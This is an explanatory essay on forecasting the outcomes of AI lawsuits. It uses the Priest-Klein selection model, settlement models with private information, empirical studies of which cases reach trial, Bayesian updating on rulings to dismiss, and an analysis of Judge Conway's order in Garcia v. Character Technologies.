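The formula for small samples assumes that each case is a separate piece of evidence, which is not true of many AI suits. In April 2025 the federal courts sent a dozen copyright suits, most of them against OpenAI and Microsoft, to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

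If Stein rules for the copyright owners in all twelve suits, a tally by suit would show twelve wins in twelve, and the formula would put copyright owners' chance of winning the next case at 13/14, or 93%. But those wins would all come from one judge's decision about one company's conduct. Counted as a single win, they would give a 67% chance.

Counting by plaintiff would be worse, because many plaintiffs can sue together. Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog, noted in June that nearly 400 local newspapers had joined to sue OpenAI and Microsoft. Suits can also be linked by a shared argument, even if they have no lawyer or judge in common. Several recent suits copy what Chat GPT Is Eating the World calls the "Shadow Library Strategy", which focuses on the pirated collections from which companies took books. These suits are likely to succeed or fail for similar reasons, even in different courts.

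The eight October suits fall somewhere between one observation and eight. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* cases form a cluster, and ρ measures how closely their outcomes move together, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for cases that always end the same way, the cluster is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent cases. At a ρ of 0.5, the eight suits are worth 1.8 cases. At 0.9 they are worth 1.1.

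Nobody knows the right value for these suits. It is higher because they share lawyers and long passages of text, but lower because they rest on the laws of eight states. A forecaster will probably be more accurate counting them as two cases than as eight.

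## Why decided cases are not a fair sample: the Priest-Klein model

Even a forecaster who groups linked suits correctly has only the suits that courts decided, and the parties helped choose those. If a company settles every suit it expects to lose, plaintiffs will lose most of the rest, even if most of the original complaints were good. This is a selection effect, in which the cases that reach judgment differ systematically from those that don't. The usual starting point is *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), which presents a mathematical model of which disputes settle and which go to trial.

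### Disputes as points on a line

Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, use a traffic accident to explain why close cases are more likely to go to trial. A driver hits a pedestrian where the speed limit is 30 miles an hour, and she is liable if she was going faster. Each side has its own evidence of her speed, which may be off by 5 miles an hour. If she was doing 50, she may believe it was 45 and the pedestrian may believe it was 55, but they agree that she will lose, so they can settle. If she was doing 30, she may believe it was 25 and the pedestrian may believe it was 35. Both then expect to win, and negotiations will probably fail.

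Priest and Klein put every dispute on such a line. A dispute's position, *y*, measures how bad the defendant's conduct was, with worse conduct further to the right. The legal standard is a cut-off, *L*. The court sees *y* accurately, and the plaintiff wins if *y* is to the right of *L*. In the Ohio man's case against the chatbot company, *y* might be how far the company's testing of medical answers fell short of what it could have done, and *L* the shortfall at which a court would call the company careless.

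The outcome of a trial is therefore certain, but the parties don't know it because neither sees *y* exactly. The plaintiff's estimate, *a*, and the defendant's estimate, *b*, each equal *y* plus a separate error. Both errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ, so σ measures how inaccurate the parties typically are. Lee and Klerman (2016) point out in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that the errors can come from misjudging the facts or misreading the law.

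Each side knows that its estimate may be wrong, so it converts the estimate into a probability. Let *P* be the plaintiff's view of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and *D* the defendant's view of that same chance. Then

*P* = Φ((*a* − *L*)/σ) and *D* = Φ((*b* − *L*)/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point *x* standard deviations from its middle. A party whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off gives the plaintiff a 50% chance. If the estimate is one σ below the cut-off, the chance is 16%, and at two σ below it is about 2%.

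### The trial condition

Let *J* be the sum the court would award, *C* the two sides' combined costs of a trial, and *S* their combined costs of settling. The plaintiff will settle for any amount that leaves her at least as well off as a trial would, which means at least *PJ* minus her trial costs plus her settlement costs. The defendant will pay up to *DJ* plus its trial costs minus its settlement costs. If her minimum is above its maximum, no deal can satisfy both. Rearranging gives the condition for a trial:

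*P* − *D* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

The parties go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the litigation costs they would together save by settling, divided by the award.

Suppose the Ohio man's case is worth $1 million, and that each side would spend $150,000 on a trial or $50,000 on settling. Then *C* is $300,000, *S* is $100,000, and (*C* − *S*)/*J* is 0.2. The table compares three versions of his case, and in each his estimate is one σ more favourable to him than the company's.

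| | Weak case | Close case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| His estimate | 2σ below the cut-off | On the cut-off | 3σ above |
| Company's estimate | 3σ below | 1σ below | 2σ above |
| *P* | 2.3% | 50% | 99.9% |
| *D* | 0.1% | 16% | 97.7% |
| Gap | 2 points | 34 points | 2 points |
| Least he will accept | Any payment | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| Most the company will pay | $100,000 | $260,000 | $1,080,000 |
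| Result | Settlement | Trial | Settlement |

The same distance on the line produces a 34-point disagreement in the middle but only a 2-point one at the edges, because a bell curve is thick in the middle and thin in the tails. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* traces the model's best-known result to this feature.

With these costs, a case exactly on the cut-off goes to trial only 32% of the time. In the other 68%, the parties settle because the plaintiff rates the claim's chance of success lower than the defendant does, or not enough higher to justify the cost of a trial. The trial rate falls to about 9% two σ from the cut-off and about 1% three σ away.

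Priest and Klein made two assumptions that look doubtful in the weak case. The first is that a plaintiff can always credibly threaten a trial. The man would spend $150,000 on a trial worth about $23,000 to him, so the company might well offer nothing and wait for him to give up. The second is that the parties settle whenever some amount would suit both, but people who bargain hard sometimes miss a deal that was available.

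The value of (*C* − *S*)/*J* is also uncertain. Priest and Klein used one-third, the share of winnings that American plaintiffs' lawyers usually take as a fee. Klerman and Lee object that the lawyer takes that third from a settlement as well as a verdict, so the fee alone gives the parties no reason to settle. With a threshold of one-third, the close case in the table would only just go to trial.

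### Five hypotheses

Klerman and Lee separate five claims in the 1984 article:

- Trial selection: the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes.
- The fifty-percent limit: as both sides get better at predicting trials, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50%, wherever the legal standard lies.
- The fifty-percent bias: the win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial.
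- Asymmetric stakes: plaintiffs win fewer than half of trials if defendants would lose more than plaintiffs would gain, and more than half if plaintiffs have more at stake.
- No inferences: selection is so strong that the win rate at trial reveals nothing about the legal standard or the people applying it.

The claims about 50% assume that the two sides have equal stakes.

Priest and Klein supported these claims with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman published the first rigorous proofs within the original set-up in 2016. They proved the claims about trial selection, the fifty-percent limit and asymmetric stakes for almost any smooth spread of disputes along the line. The fifty-percent bias holds when the parties predict very accurately. When they don't, it holds for some spreads of disputes, including a bell curve, but can fail for others. The no-inferences claim is false under most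 plausible assumptions, as Klerman and Lee had shown in 2014.

The fifty-percent limit follows from two facts. First, a case slightly above the cut-off is as likely to go to trial as one equally far below it, because the parties' errors are equally likely to fall on either side. Second, when the errors are tiny, only cases very near the cut-off go to trial. Disputes are spread almost evenly over such a short stretch, so about as many lie just above the cut-off as just below.

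How strong this pull is depends on how accurate the parties are. Suppose disputes are spread along the line in a bell curve, the law is hard on plaintiffs, and they would win only 20% if every dispute went to trial. With (*C* − *S*)/*J* still at 0.2, the model gives roughly these results:

| σ, compared with the spread of disputes | Share of disputes tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
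| Equal | 22% | 25% |
| Half | 13% | 33% |
| One-tenth | 3% | 46% |

The win rate gets close to 50% only when nearly every dispute settles. Priest and Klein thought this was true of American courts because they assumed that nearly every case that didn't reach trial had settled. The settlement rate is nearer two-thirds, so Klerman and Lee conclude that parties predict outcomes much less accurately than the 50% result requires, and that this result probably has little bearing on real cases. A forecaster should not assume that plaintiffs will win half of AI trials, or be surprised by a different win rate.

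### When one side has more to lose

A verdict against a manufacturer can damage its reputation and help other plaintiffs, so the company may lose far more than the winning plaintiff gains. Lee and Klerman cite product liability as an example of a defendant with more at stake. They cite patents as an example of a plaintiff with more at stake, because if a court strikes down a patent, its owner can no longer enforce it against anyone.

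To allow for this, let *J* be what the defendant would lose and α*J* what the plaintiff would gain. The trial condition becomes

α*P* − *D* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*

If α is below 1, the defendant has more at stake. Suppose the Ohio man would still win $1 million, but a loss would cost the company a further $1 million in other suits. Then *J* is $2 million, α is 0.5, and (*C* − *S*)/*J* falls to 0.1. In the close case, the man still won't take less than $400,000, but the company will pay up to about $417,000, so the case that went to trial when the stakes were equal now settles.

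The cases that still go to trial are ones the company expects to win. Since *P* can't exceed 100%, the condition requires *D* to be below 40%, however confident the man is. If a loss would cost the company a total of $10 million, *D* would have to be below 8%. Plaintiffs would then lose most trials even if the law and the facts favoured them in most disputes.

### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein's model assumes that both sides are equally uncertain about how a case will turn out. But a chatbot company has its own test results, so it knows more than the person suing it. Economists who worked on settlement in the 1980s mostly built models in which one side has private information and the other has to bargain without it.

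The best-known settlement model in which one side knows more than the other is Bebchuk's (1984), from *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*. The defendant knows its chance of losing, while the plaintiff knows only the range of possible chances. The plaintiff makes one demand, which the defendant accepts or refuses. Daughety and Reinganum (2014) explain in *Settlement and Trial* that defendants accept if they expect to do badly in court and refuse if they expect to do well.

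Suppose the Ohio man knows only that the company's chance of losing lies between 20% and 60%, with every value equally likely. The award would again be $1 million, and settling would save each side $100,000. His best demand is $500,000, which the company will accept if its chance of losing is at least 40%. With a 50% chance of losing, the company expects a trial to cost it $600,000, counting the $100,000 that settling would save, so it accepts. With a 30% chance, it expects a trial to cost $400,000, so it refuses.

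The companies that go to trial therefore have between a 20% and a 40% chance of losing, and plaintiffs win 30% of those trials. Plaintiffs would have won 40% if every dispute had gone to trial, and 50% if only the disputes that settled had. Nobody in this example has made a mistake. The man could have avoided a trial by asking for $300,000, which every company would pay, but by asking for more he averages $350,000, even after the extra cost of the trials.

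In a 1986 model, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde reversed the roles, so that the plaintiff knows how badly she was hurt and the defendant does not. Both know the chance of liability, and the plaintiff makes the demand. If defendants paid every high demand, plaintiffs with small injuries would exaggerate, so defendants refuse high demands more often than low ones. A badly injured plaintiff still asks for a lot, because she can expect a large award at trial if the defendant refuses. As a result, cases that go to trial involve larger injuries, on average, than those that settle.

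Both kinds of private information could matter in a chatbot injury case, since the plaintiff knows her medical history and the company knows what its tests found. Klerman and colleagues note that when each side has private information of this kind, the cases that go to trial tend to have higher damages and a lower chance of liability. If AI injury suits follow this pattern, plaintiffs will win few trials but receive large awards, and neither the win rate nor the average award will reflect the typical claim.

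In these models, plaintiffs' win rate at trial doesn't tend toward 50%. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, proved that a standard settlement model can yield any win rate at trial, and that plaintiffs might have won the settled cases at any other rate had they gone to trial. In the Ohio example, moving the range of plaintiffs' chances from 20–60% to 60–100%, with the same bargaining process, raises the best demand to $900,000 and plaintiffs' win rate at trial from 30% to 70%. Gelbach (2016) found that Shavell's result holds quite generally, even when both parties' beliefs are highly accurate.

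Klerman and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They kept Priest and Klein's line and gave each side an imperfect view of the same facts, but had one party make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Close cases still tended to go to trial, but the win rate favoured whoever made the offer. A plaintiff who makes the offer will settle nearly all the cases she is likely to lose and also those she is almost certain to win. The cases she takes to trial fall in between, where she is slightly more likely to win than lose, so plaintiffs win more than half of them. A 60% win rate could therefore come from close cases that slightly favour plaintiffs, even if the law doesn't strongly favour them.

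### A developer with hundreds of suits

In Priest and Klein's model, if each suit stands alone and the stakes are equal, the close cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them if both sides can predict trials well. A chatbot developer that holds the internal test records and faces 300 suits over similar injuries has more at stake in each suit than the plaintiff does, because a finding that the design was defective would strengthen the other 299 claims. The developer therefore has reason to settle suits it would otherwise fight, and to go to trial mainly where it expects to win.

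The remaining suits can also give a confident developer a reason to seek a trial. Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models*, describe a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Jong Goo Yi in which the result of one suit changes the odds in the next. The defendant raises its offer to avoid a ruling if its chance of losing the first suit is above a certain threshold, and lowers its offer to get a ruling if that chance is below it, so the suits that reach judgment are the ones that look good for the defendant.

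The test records lead to the same prediction for a different reason. The developer settles if the records are bad and goes to trial if they are good. But the records concern one product, so they affect all three hundred suits at once. Daughety and Reinganum examined this situation in an earlier model, with two plaintiffs suing the same defendant in turn. The defendants with the strongest position go to trial in the first suit and the rest settle, so the second plaintiff can infer from a settlement that the defendant's position is not among the strongest, and adjust her demand. More defendants settle the first suit if they can keep the terms confidential.

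So if several developers face such suits, the first trials will tend to involve the ones with the cleanest records. Wins by those developers would be weak evidence of how a competitor that has settled every suit would fare at trial.

Unequal stakes and private records both predict that plaintiffs will lose most trials, so a low win rate can't show which is responsible. A better clue is whether the developer keeps its advantage once plaintiffs see the records. In a model by Joel Sobel, summarised in Daughety and Reinganum's 2014 survey, making the defendant disclose its information before the final round of bargaining always reduces the chance of a trial and leaves the plaintiff better off. If secret records explain the developer's early wins, its advantage should shrink as lawyers who have seen the documents in one suit bring others, unless a court order or a confidential settlement stops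 them from using what they learned. If unequal stakes explain the wins, the advantage should last as long as other suits are pending.

The records matter less to a forecast of the legal rule. They may show whether the developer was careless, but not whether a chatbot is a product, and neither side has secret information about how an appellate court will decide that question. The parties are therefore more like those in Priest and Klein's model, who are both guessing, and their errors are probably large because they have no appellate decision to guide them. In the table of win rates, large errors led to more trials and a win rate near the one that all disputes would have produced, so the earliest rulings may be less distorted than later ones in this respect.

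The stakes are still unequal, though, most of all when the rule itself is in question, because an appellate holding would affect all three hundred suits. If developers settle the cases most likely to produce a holding that a chatbot is a product, Ana's probability that the first appellate opinion will contain that holding should be lower than her probability for a chatbot suit picked at random. She might reduce it less if the plaintiffs' lawyers also have many suits pending, since they would gain from the holding and could refuse to settle a case likely to produce it.

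## What studies show about selection, and how far win rates can be trusted

Ana's adjustment assumes that developers settle the suits they are likely to lose. That is hard to test because settled suits have no verdicts to compare with those in tried suits. Many researchers have looked only at trials and asked whether plaintiffs win half of them. Nearly all found that they don't, but Klerman and Lee point out that this proves little, since the 50% prediction holds only if the stakes are equal and both sides predict trial outcomes very accurately. A few studies have done better by finding out how strong the settled cases were.

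### Looking inside settled cases

For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and scored, on a six-point scale, how likely it was that a medical error had caused the injury. They found an error in 889 claims and none in 515, and most of the rest involved no injury.

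Of the claims without an error, 23% went to trial, compared with 10% of those with one. Plaintiffs won 9% of the trials of claims without an error and 43% of the trials of claims with one, for an overall win rate of 21%. Of the claims resolved out of court, 77% of those with an error and 34% of those without one led to a payment.

These figures give a rough measure of the selection effect. If every claim had gone to trial, and juries had treated each kind of claim as they did in the actual trials, plaintiffs would have won about 30%, nine points more than they did. Even 30% may be too low. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor of a valid claim going unpaid. They suggest that juries are hard on injured patients, in which case 30% is about right. But insurers may also have settled the strongest valid claims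 and fought the others, in which case the figure would be higher.

The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their scores. Second reviewers reread a tenth of the files, and their agreement with the first reviewers about errors had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Juries in thirteenth-century England gave verdicts in cases that had already settled, which no modern court does. Victims of crime, or their relatives, prosecuted offenders themselves and often accepted money to stop. From 1239, judges usually sent the accused to a jury anyway. They could do this without the prosecutor's help because the jurors were local men expected to know what had happened. In 1247, for example, a man named John accused Ivo Quarel of wounding him with a hatchet and then framing him as a thief. The two settled, and John told the judges he no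 longer wanted to prosecute. The jurors reported that Ivo had done it, and Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, analysed 240 such cases from 1239 to 1263, when many defendants would not yet have expected a trial after settling. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the 60 settled cases and 37% of the 123 contested ones. (Klerman and Lee's later survey mistakenly swaps these two percentages.) In the 57 cases that prosecutors had dropped without settling, juries found 74% of defendants innocent. Across all 240 cases, juries found about 45% of defendants guilty as charged, so the contested trials understated the overall rate by about eight points, close to the gap in the malpractice claims.

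Klerman attributes the pattern to unequal stakes. A convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king, and the prosecutor received none of it. But defendants also knew better than anyone whether they were guilty, and that private information would explain the pattern equally well. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. More than half of the known settlements have no recorded verdict, and in another 100 cases the records don't show whether the parties settled. Klerman argues that the missing cases would have to be implausibly different from the recorded ones to erase the pattern.

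### The New York closing statements

The best evidence against selection comes from New York. Since 1957, lawyers there who work for a share of the winnings have had to file a confidential statement of the amount recovered when a case ends, even if it settled. Helland, Klerman and colleagues obtained a court order to study the statements filed in Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013 (*Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, 2017). The 84% settlement rate mentioned earlier comes from this study.

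Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, compared the settlements with the trial awards, each multiplied by the overall chance of winning. The averages and distributions were almost identical. One interpretation, they write, is that selection effects are small or nonexistent.

This comparison could miss an important kind of selection because it looks only at the chance of winning multiplied by the size of the award. Suppose the settled suits had a 50% chance of winning $200,000 and the tried suits a 25% chance of winning $400,000. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but plaintiffs would win half as often in the tried suits. Models in which each side has private information predict roughly this pattern. The difference matters for estimating how often chatbot makers are at fault, though not for forecasting total payouts.

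The New York result also doesn't hold everywhere. In the malpractice data, out-of-court payments averaged $462,099. Plaintiffs who won at trial averaged $799,365, but only 21% won, so the average across all trials was about $168,000. According to Klerman and Lee's summary, Leandra Lederman found that tax disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial.

### The pull toward 50%

*The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) tests the 50% prediction by comparing types of case and judges. Plaintiffs win close to half of trials when only around 10% of cases are tried, but the win rate can vary widely when trials are common. Waldfogel also estimated that defendants have more at stake in torts, while plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property cases, and that tort outcomes were the hardest to predict. These estimates fit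 the previous section's assumptions about chatbot injury suits, but Waldfogel inferred the stakes from a fitted model rather than observing them directly.

Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, repeated the exercise with 476,709 cases from Taiwan. Only 24% of suits there settle, and plaintiffs win at least part of their claim in about 86% of the rest. The study grouped the cases by court, procedure, subject and year. Groups with higher settlement rates had win rates closer to 50%, but the effect was small. Outside debt collection, a settlement rate ten percentage points higher went with a win rate about one point closer to 50%. The study found no effect among cases worth more than $75,000.

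The evidence on unequal stakes is weaker. A 1996 study by Daniel Kessler and colleagues, also covered in Klerman and Lee's survey, found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more to lose, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

### Can a change in the win rate reveal a change in the law?

Klerman and Lee (2014) argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that a change in the law still affects trial win rates, though less than it would without selection, because selection is only partial. They are replying to Priest and Klein's claim that win rates support no inferences about the law. On Priest and Klein's account, when a rule becomes more favorable to plaintiffs, defendants settle more of the cases they would now lose, so the cases that go to trial are again the close ones and the win rate stays the same.

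The Priest-Klein model can show by how much. Suppose plaintiffs would win 20% of all disputes under the old rule and 30% under a new one, with everything else as in the earlier table of win rates.

| Parties' typical error, compared with the spread of disputes | Win rate at trial, old rule | Win rate at trial, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 34% |
| Half | 33% | 39% |
| One-tenth | 46% | 47% |

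A ten-point change in the law shifts the win rate by nine points, six points or one point, depending on the row. The first two rows are more realistic than the last because real parties' errors are probably large.

Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test, a 1995 study by Peter Siegelman and John Donohue of job-discrimination suits over the business cycle. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession have more trouble finding new ones and are therefore more likely to sue, even over weak claims. If selection completely hid this change in the strength of claims, the win rate at trial would have stayed the same. It fell, which supports Klerman and Lee. But the law had not changed, so someone watching those trials might have concluded that the courts had turned against employees, when the cases had become weaker.

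Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, thinks Klerman and Lee are too optimistic about how far win rates can be trusted. A new rule changes the plaintiff's odds in the cases that would go to trial either way. It also changes which cases go to trial, since some that would have been tried now settle and others that would have settled are now tried. This second effect on the win rate can outweigh the first.

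Twelve hypothetical chatbot suits illustrate his argument. They follow Bebchuk's model, in which only the developer knows its chance of losing. The award is again $1 million, and settling saves each side $100,000. At first, the developer has a 10% chance of losing in four suits, 30% in four and 60% in four. Then a court adopts a rule that helps plaintiffs, and the developer's chance of losing rises in three of the four weakest suits, to 60% in version A and 30% in version B.

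| | Old rule | New rule, version A | New rule, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits at 10%, 30% and 60% | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 7, 4 |
| Plaintiff's best demand | $700,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| Suits tried | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Win rate if all were tried | 33% | 46% | 38% |
| Win rate at trial | 20% | 26% | 10% |

The new rule helps plaintiffs in both versions, but in version B their win rate at trial is cut in half because of the settlement demand they choose. Only developers with a 60% chance of losing will pay $700,000. Lowering the demand to $400,000 gives up $300,000 in each of those four suits, but it also settles the seven suits with a 30% chance, gaining the plaintiff $200,000 in each. The lower demand therefore brings in more overall, and only the weakest suit is left for trial.

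Klerman and Lee's proof excludes version B by assuming that a new rule multiplies the number of suits by a factor that rises with their strength. From the weakest suits to the strongest, the factors are 0.25, 1 and 1.75 in version A, which fits, but 0.25, 1.75 and 1 in version B. Gelbach argues that a rule favouring plaintiffs can fairly be expected only to make suits stronger in general, and that assuming the more specific pattern is almost assuming that selection doesn't matter. Klerman and Lee acknowledged this limit, though Gelbach complains that they left most of the discussion to an online appendix.

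He objects similarly to their proof for the Priest-Klein model, which requires the spread of disputes to be "log-concave", a mathematical condition that a bell curve satisfies. He plots a curve that looks almost identical to a bell curve but fails the condition. This example is weaker than it looks, because the curve fails the condition only about seven standard deviations from its middle, where there are almost no disputes. His better point is that a dispute's position on the line is an abstraction, so nobody can check the shape of the spread.

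Gelbach shows that the win rate can move the wrong way, but not how often it does. In examples like his, anyone counting settlements as well as verdicts would also see a warning sign, because the number of suits tried falls from eight to one in version B.

### A working rule

For a forecaster, this suggests three checks before treating a change in the win rate as a change in the law.

1. Look for the legal change itself. Doctrine changes through opinions and statutes that anyone can read. If nobody can point to one, a change in the suits or in the jurors is a likelier explanation.
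2. Compare similar suits. The type of claim and the kind of plaintiff should match, and so should the reasons people had for suing. In *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1996), Eisenberg and Henry Farber found from over 200,000 federal cases that individuals who sue go to trial more often than companies do and win less often.
3. Check the share of suits that end in a verdict. If it has stayed about the same, the win rate has probably moved in the same direction as the law. The change across all suits is then likely to be larger than the change at trial, except when win rates are close to 0% or 100%, where trials can exaggerate it. If the share has moved a lot, the win rate alone says little about which way the law went.

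The level of a win rate needs a different correction. If defendants have more to lose or know more, trial win rates will tend to understate how plaintiffs would do across all suits, so the forecaster should adjust upward. The malpractice and medieval figures both suggest an adjustment of eight or nine percentage points, though neither field is much like AI. If plaintiffs have more to lose, as Waldfogel estimated for contract and property cases, the adjustment should be downward.

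### An invented run of chatbot verdicts

Suppose 100 chatbot injury suits end in a given year. Juries decide 30 of them, and plaintiffs win nine, or 30%. Developers have more at stake and hold the test records, so they are likely to settle the suits they expect to lose. Plaintiffs' chances across all 100 suits were therefore probably nearer 40%.

An appellate court then holds that a chatbot is a product. The next year another 100 similar suits end, but juries decide only ten of them, and plaintiffs win one of those. A newspaper reports that plaintiffs' win rate has fallen from 30% to 10% and that the ruling has made no difference.

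Chance alone could explain some of this. If plaintiffs' odds had stayed at 30%, they would win one or none of ten trials about 15% of the time. The larger problem is that 20 suits that would have gone to a jury the year before no longer did. If plaintiffs would have won eight of those, they would again have won nine of 30. If they would have won more than eight, their position improved even though their win rate at trial fell by two-thirds. They could plausibly have won that many, because a developer would most want to settle the suits that the ruling made dangerous. An insurer who took the 10% as good news might cut its premiums just as its payouts were rising.

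Now suppose instead that juries decided 30 suits in the second year as well, and plaintiffs won 17. If nothing had changed, a rise that large would happen by chance only about one time in forty. The share of suits reaching a verdict is the same, and the ruling could explain the change, so this would be good evidence that the ruling had helped plaintiffs. Their chances across all suits would probably have risen by more than the 27 points seen at trial.

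Without the appellate ruling, the same 17 wins would be evidence of stronger suits or angrier jurors. The insurer should still raise its premiums, but Ana would have little reason to change her 75%.

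## Reading dismissals and refusals to dismiss

Most AI suits are too recent to have produced a verdict, so much of the evidence about the rules comes from trial judges' rulings on motions to dismiss. How much a ruling reveals about the eventual rule depends on the judge's reasons, though reporters tend to present each one as a win or a loss for the AI industry.

A forecaster can first state the ground of the ruling in one sentence, leaving out who won, and then ask whether that ground would come up again in a suit by a different person against a different company. If it wouldn't, the forecast should stay where it was. If it would, the forecaster estimates how much more likely the ruling would be if courts were heading toward one rule rather than the other, and adjusts the forecast accordingly.

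A trial judge's ruling in 2025 can be evidence about the rule an appellate court will adopt in 2029, because both courts read the same older cases and hear much the same arguments. If the arguments for plaintiffs are strong enough to win on appeal, they will probably persuade more trial judges too.

### What one refusal is worth

Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that a plaintiff-friendly rule will prevail, such as one treating chatbots as products. A judge then refuses to dismiss an injury suit. The forecaster thinks judges refuse 80% of the time if the rule will prevail and 50% of the time if it won't. Out of 100 such situations, the rule will prevail in 40, and the judge refuses in 32 of those. It won't prevail in the other 60, and the judge refuses in 30 of those. The rule therefore prevails in 32 of the 62 situations with a refusal, so the forecaster's estimate rises from 40% to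 about 52%.

The refusal raises the forecast by only 12 points because refusals are common either way. The judge has to assume that the plaintiff's story is true, and may want to see evidence before deciding a new question. A dismissal would change the forecast more, cutting it from 40% to 21% on the same assumptions, since judges dismiss in 8 of the first 40 situations and 30 of the other 60.

The same sum is quicker in odds, where 40% is 2 to 3:

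new odds = old odds × (chance of the ruling under one rule ÷ chance under the other)

Here that is 2/3 × 80/50, or about 1.07 to 1. Only the ratio of the two refusal rates matters. If judges refused 90% of the time under one rule and 80% under the other, a refusal would move the forecast from 40% to 43%. If they refused 80% and 20% of the time, a refusal would move it to 73%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI suits, so the forecaster has to estimate them by reading the opinion.

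A second refusal to dismiss is usually weaker evidence than the first, because judges read each other's opinions and are more likely to refuse, under either rule, when they can cite a colleague's refusal. If the second judge had decided independently, the forecast would rise from 52% to 63%. If the first refusal raises the chance of a second to 90% under one rule and 75% under the other, the forecast rises only to 56%.

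### The *Garcia* order

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after starting the company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025).

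Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The claims for strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death survived. Conway's reasons differed considerably in how far they apply to other cases.

| Question | Conway's answer | Would the ground recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the companies owe a duty of care? | Yes, on the facts alleged, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control | In Florida; other states have their own tests |
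| Must a parent allege that she usually heeded warnings? | No, because Conway knew of no authority requiring it | Probably, in many failure-to-warn suits |
| Did the company deceive users? | Garcia gave enough detail about characters that insisted they were real people | Only for chatbots that pose as people |
| Did the chats violate a Florida child-protection statute? | The claim survived because both sides offered only bare assertions | No |
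| Could Google be liable? | Yes, if it supplied the technology and knew the dangers, as Garcia alleged | Rarely, since it depends on Google's dealings with one company |
| Could Garcia recover for emotional distress? | No, because the conduct was not outrageous enough and was not directed at her | In Florida, for most parents who learn of the chats later |

Conway ruled narrowly on product liability. She noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, information or words as products, though some treat the thing that delivers them as one. She found that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about both, and her complaints about the app included that it lacked age checks, reporting tools and a way to exclude indecent content, and that it was programmed to give characters human mannerisms.

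Conway had no binding precedent on the point. The closest Florida decision she cited was a state trial court's 2022 ruling that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. She also quoted a recommendation to treat the dating app Grindr as a product, but the court in that case never adopted it.

The boundary between the app and its expressions is also unclear. Character.AI's characters seemed human partly because they wrote things like "Uhm", which is both a design choice and an expression. The Ohio man's suit would be harder because his injury came from a false sentence about two medicines. Under Conway's distinction, he would have to blame a feature of the app, perhaps the lack of any check against a list of dangerous drug combinations.

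The companies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, which will help other chatbot companies if other judges follow her. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage", because the companies had compared the characters to figures in video games and people on social media without explaining what made them alike. She also seemed to doubt the argument itself. She quoted Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in an earlier case whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

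Conway's ruling on speech rested mainly on the companies' failure to develop their argument, which the next company to make it can fix. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The group has a side in this dispute, but its point about older cases is a good reason for a forecaster to start with fairly high odds that the companies will win on speech, then lower them a little because of Conway's order.

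The product ruling should change a forecast more than an ordinary refusal to dismiss because Conway gave a reason that other judges can reuse. Suppose that, the day before the order, a forecaster put 40% on appellate courts holding that chatbots are at least partly products. She might think a trial judge would draw Conway's line between app and content 45% of the time if appellate courts were going to reach that holding, and 20% of the time otherwise. The order would then raise her forecast to 60%, compared with 52% for an ordinary refusal. Ana shouldn't make the same adjustment now, because she arrived at her 75% in 2026, when anyone following the subject already knew about *Garcia*.

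No higher court has reviewed Conway's reasoning. In July 2025 she refused to let the companies appeal immediately (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025), and the case settled six months later.

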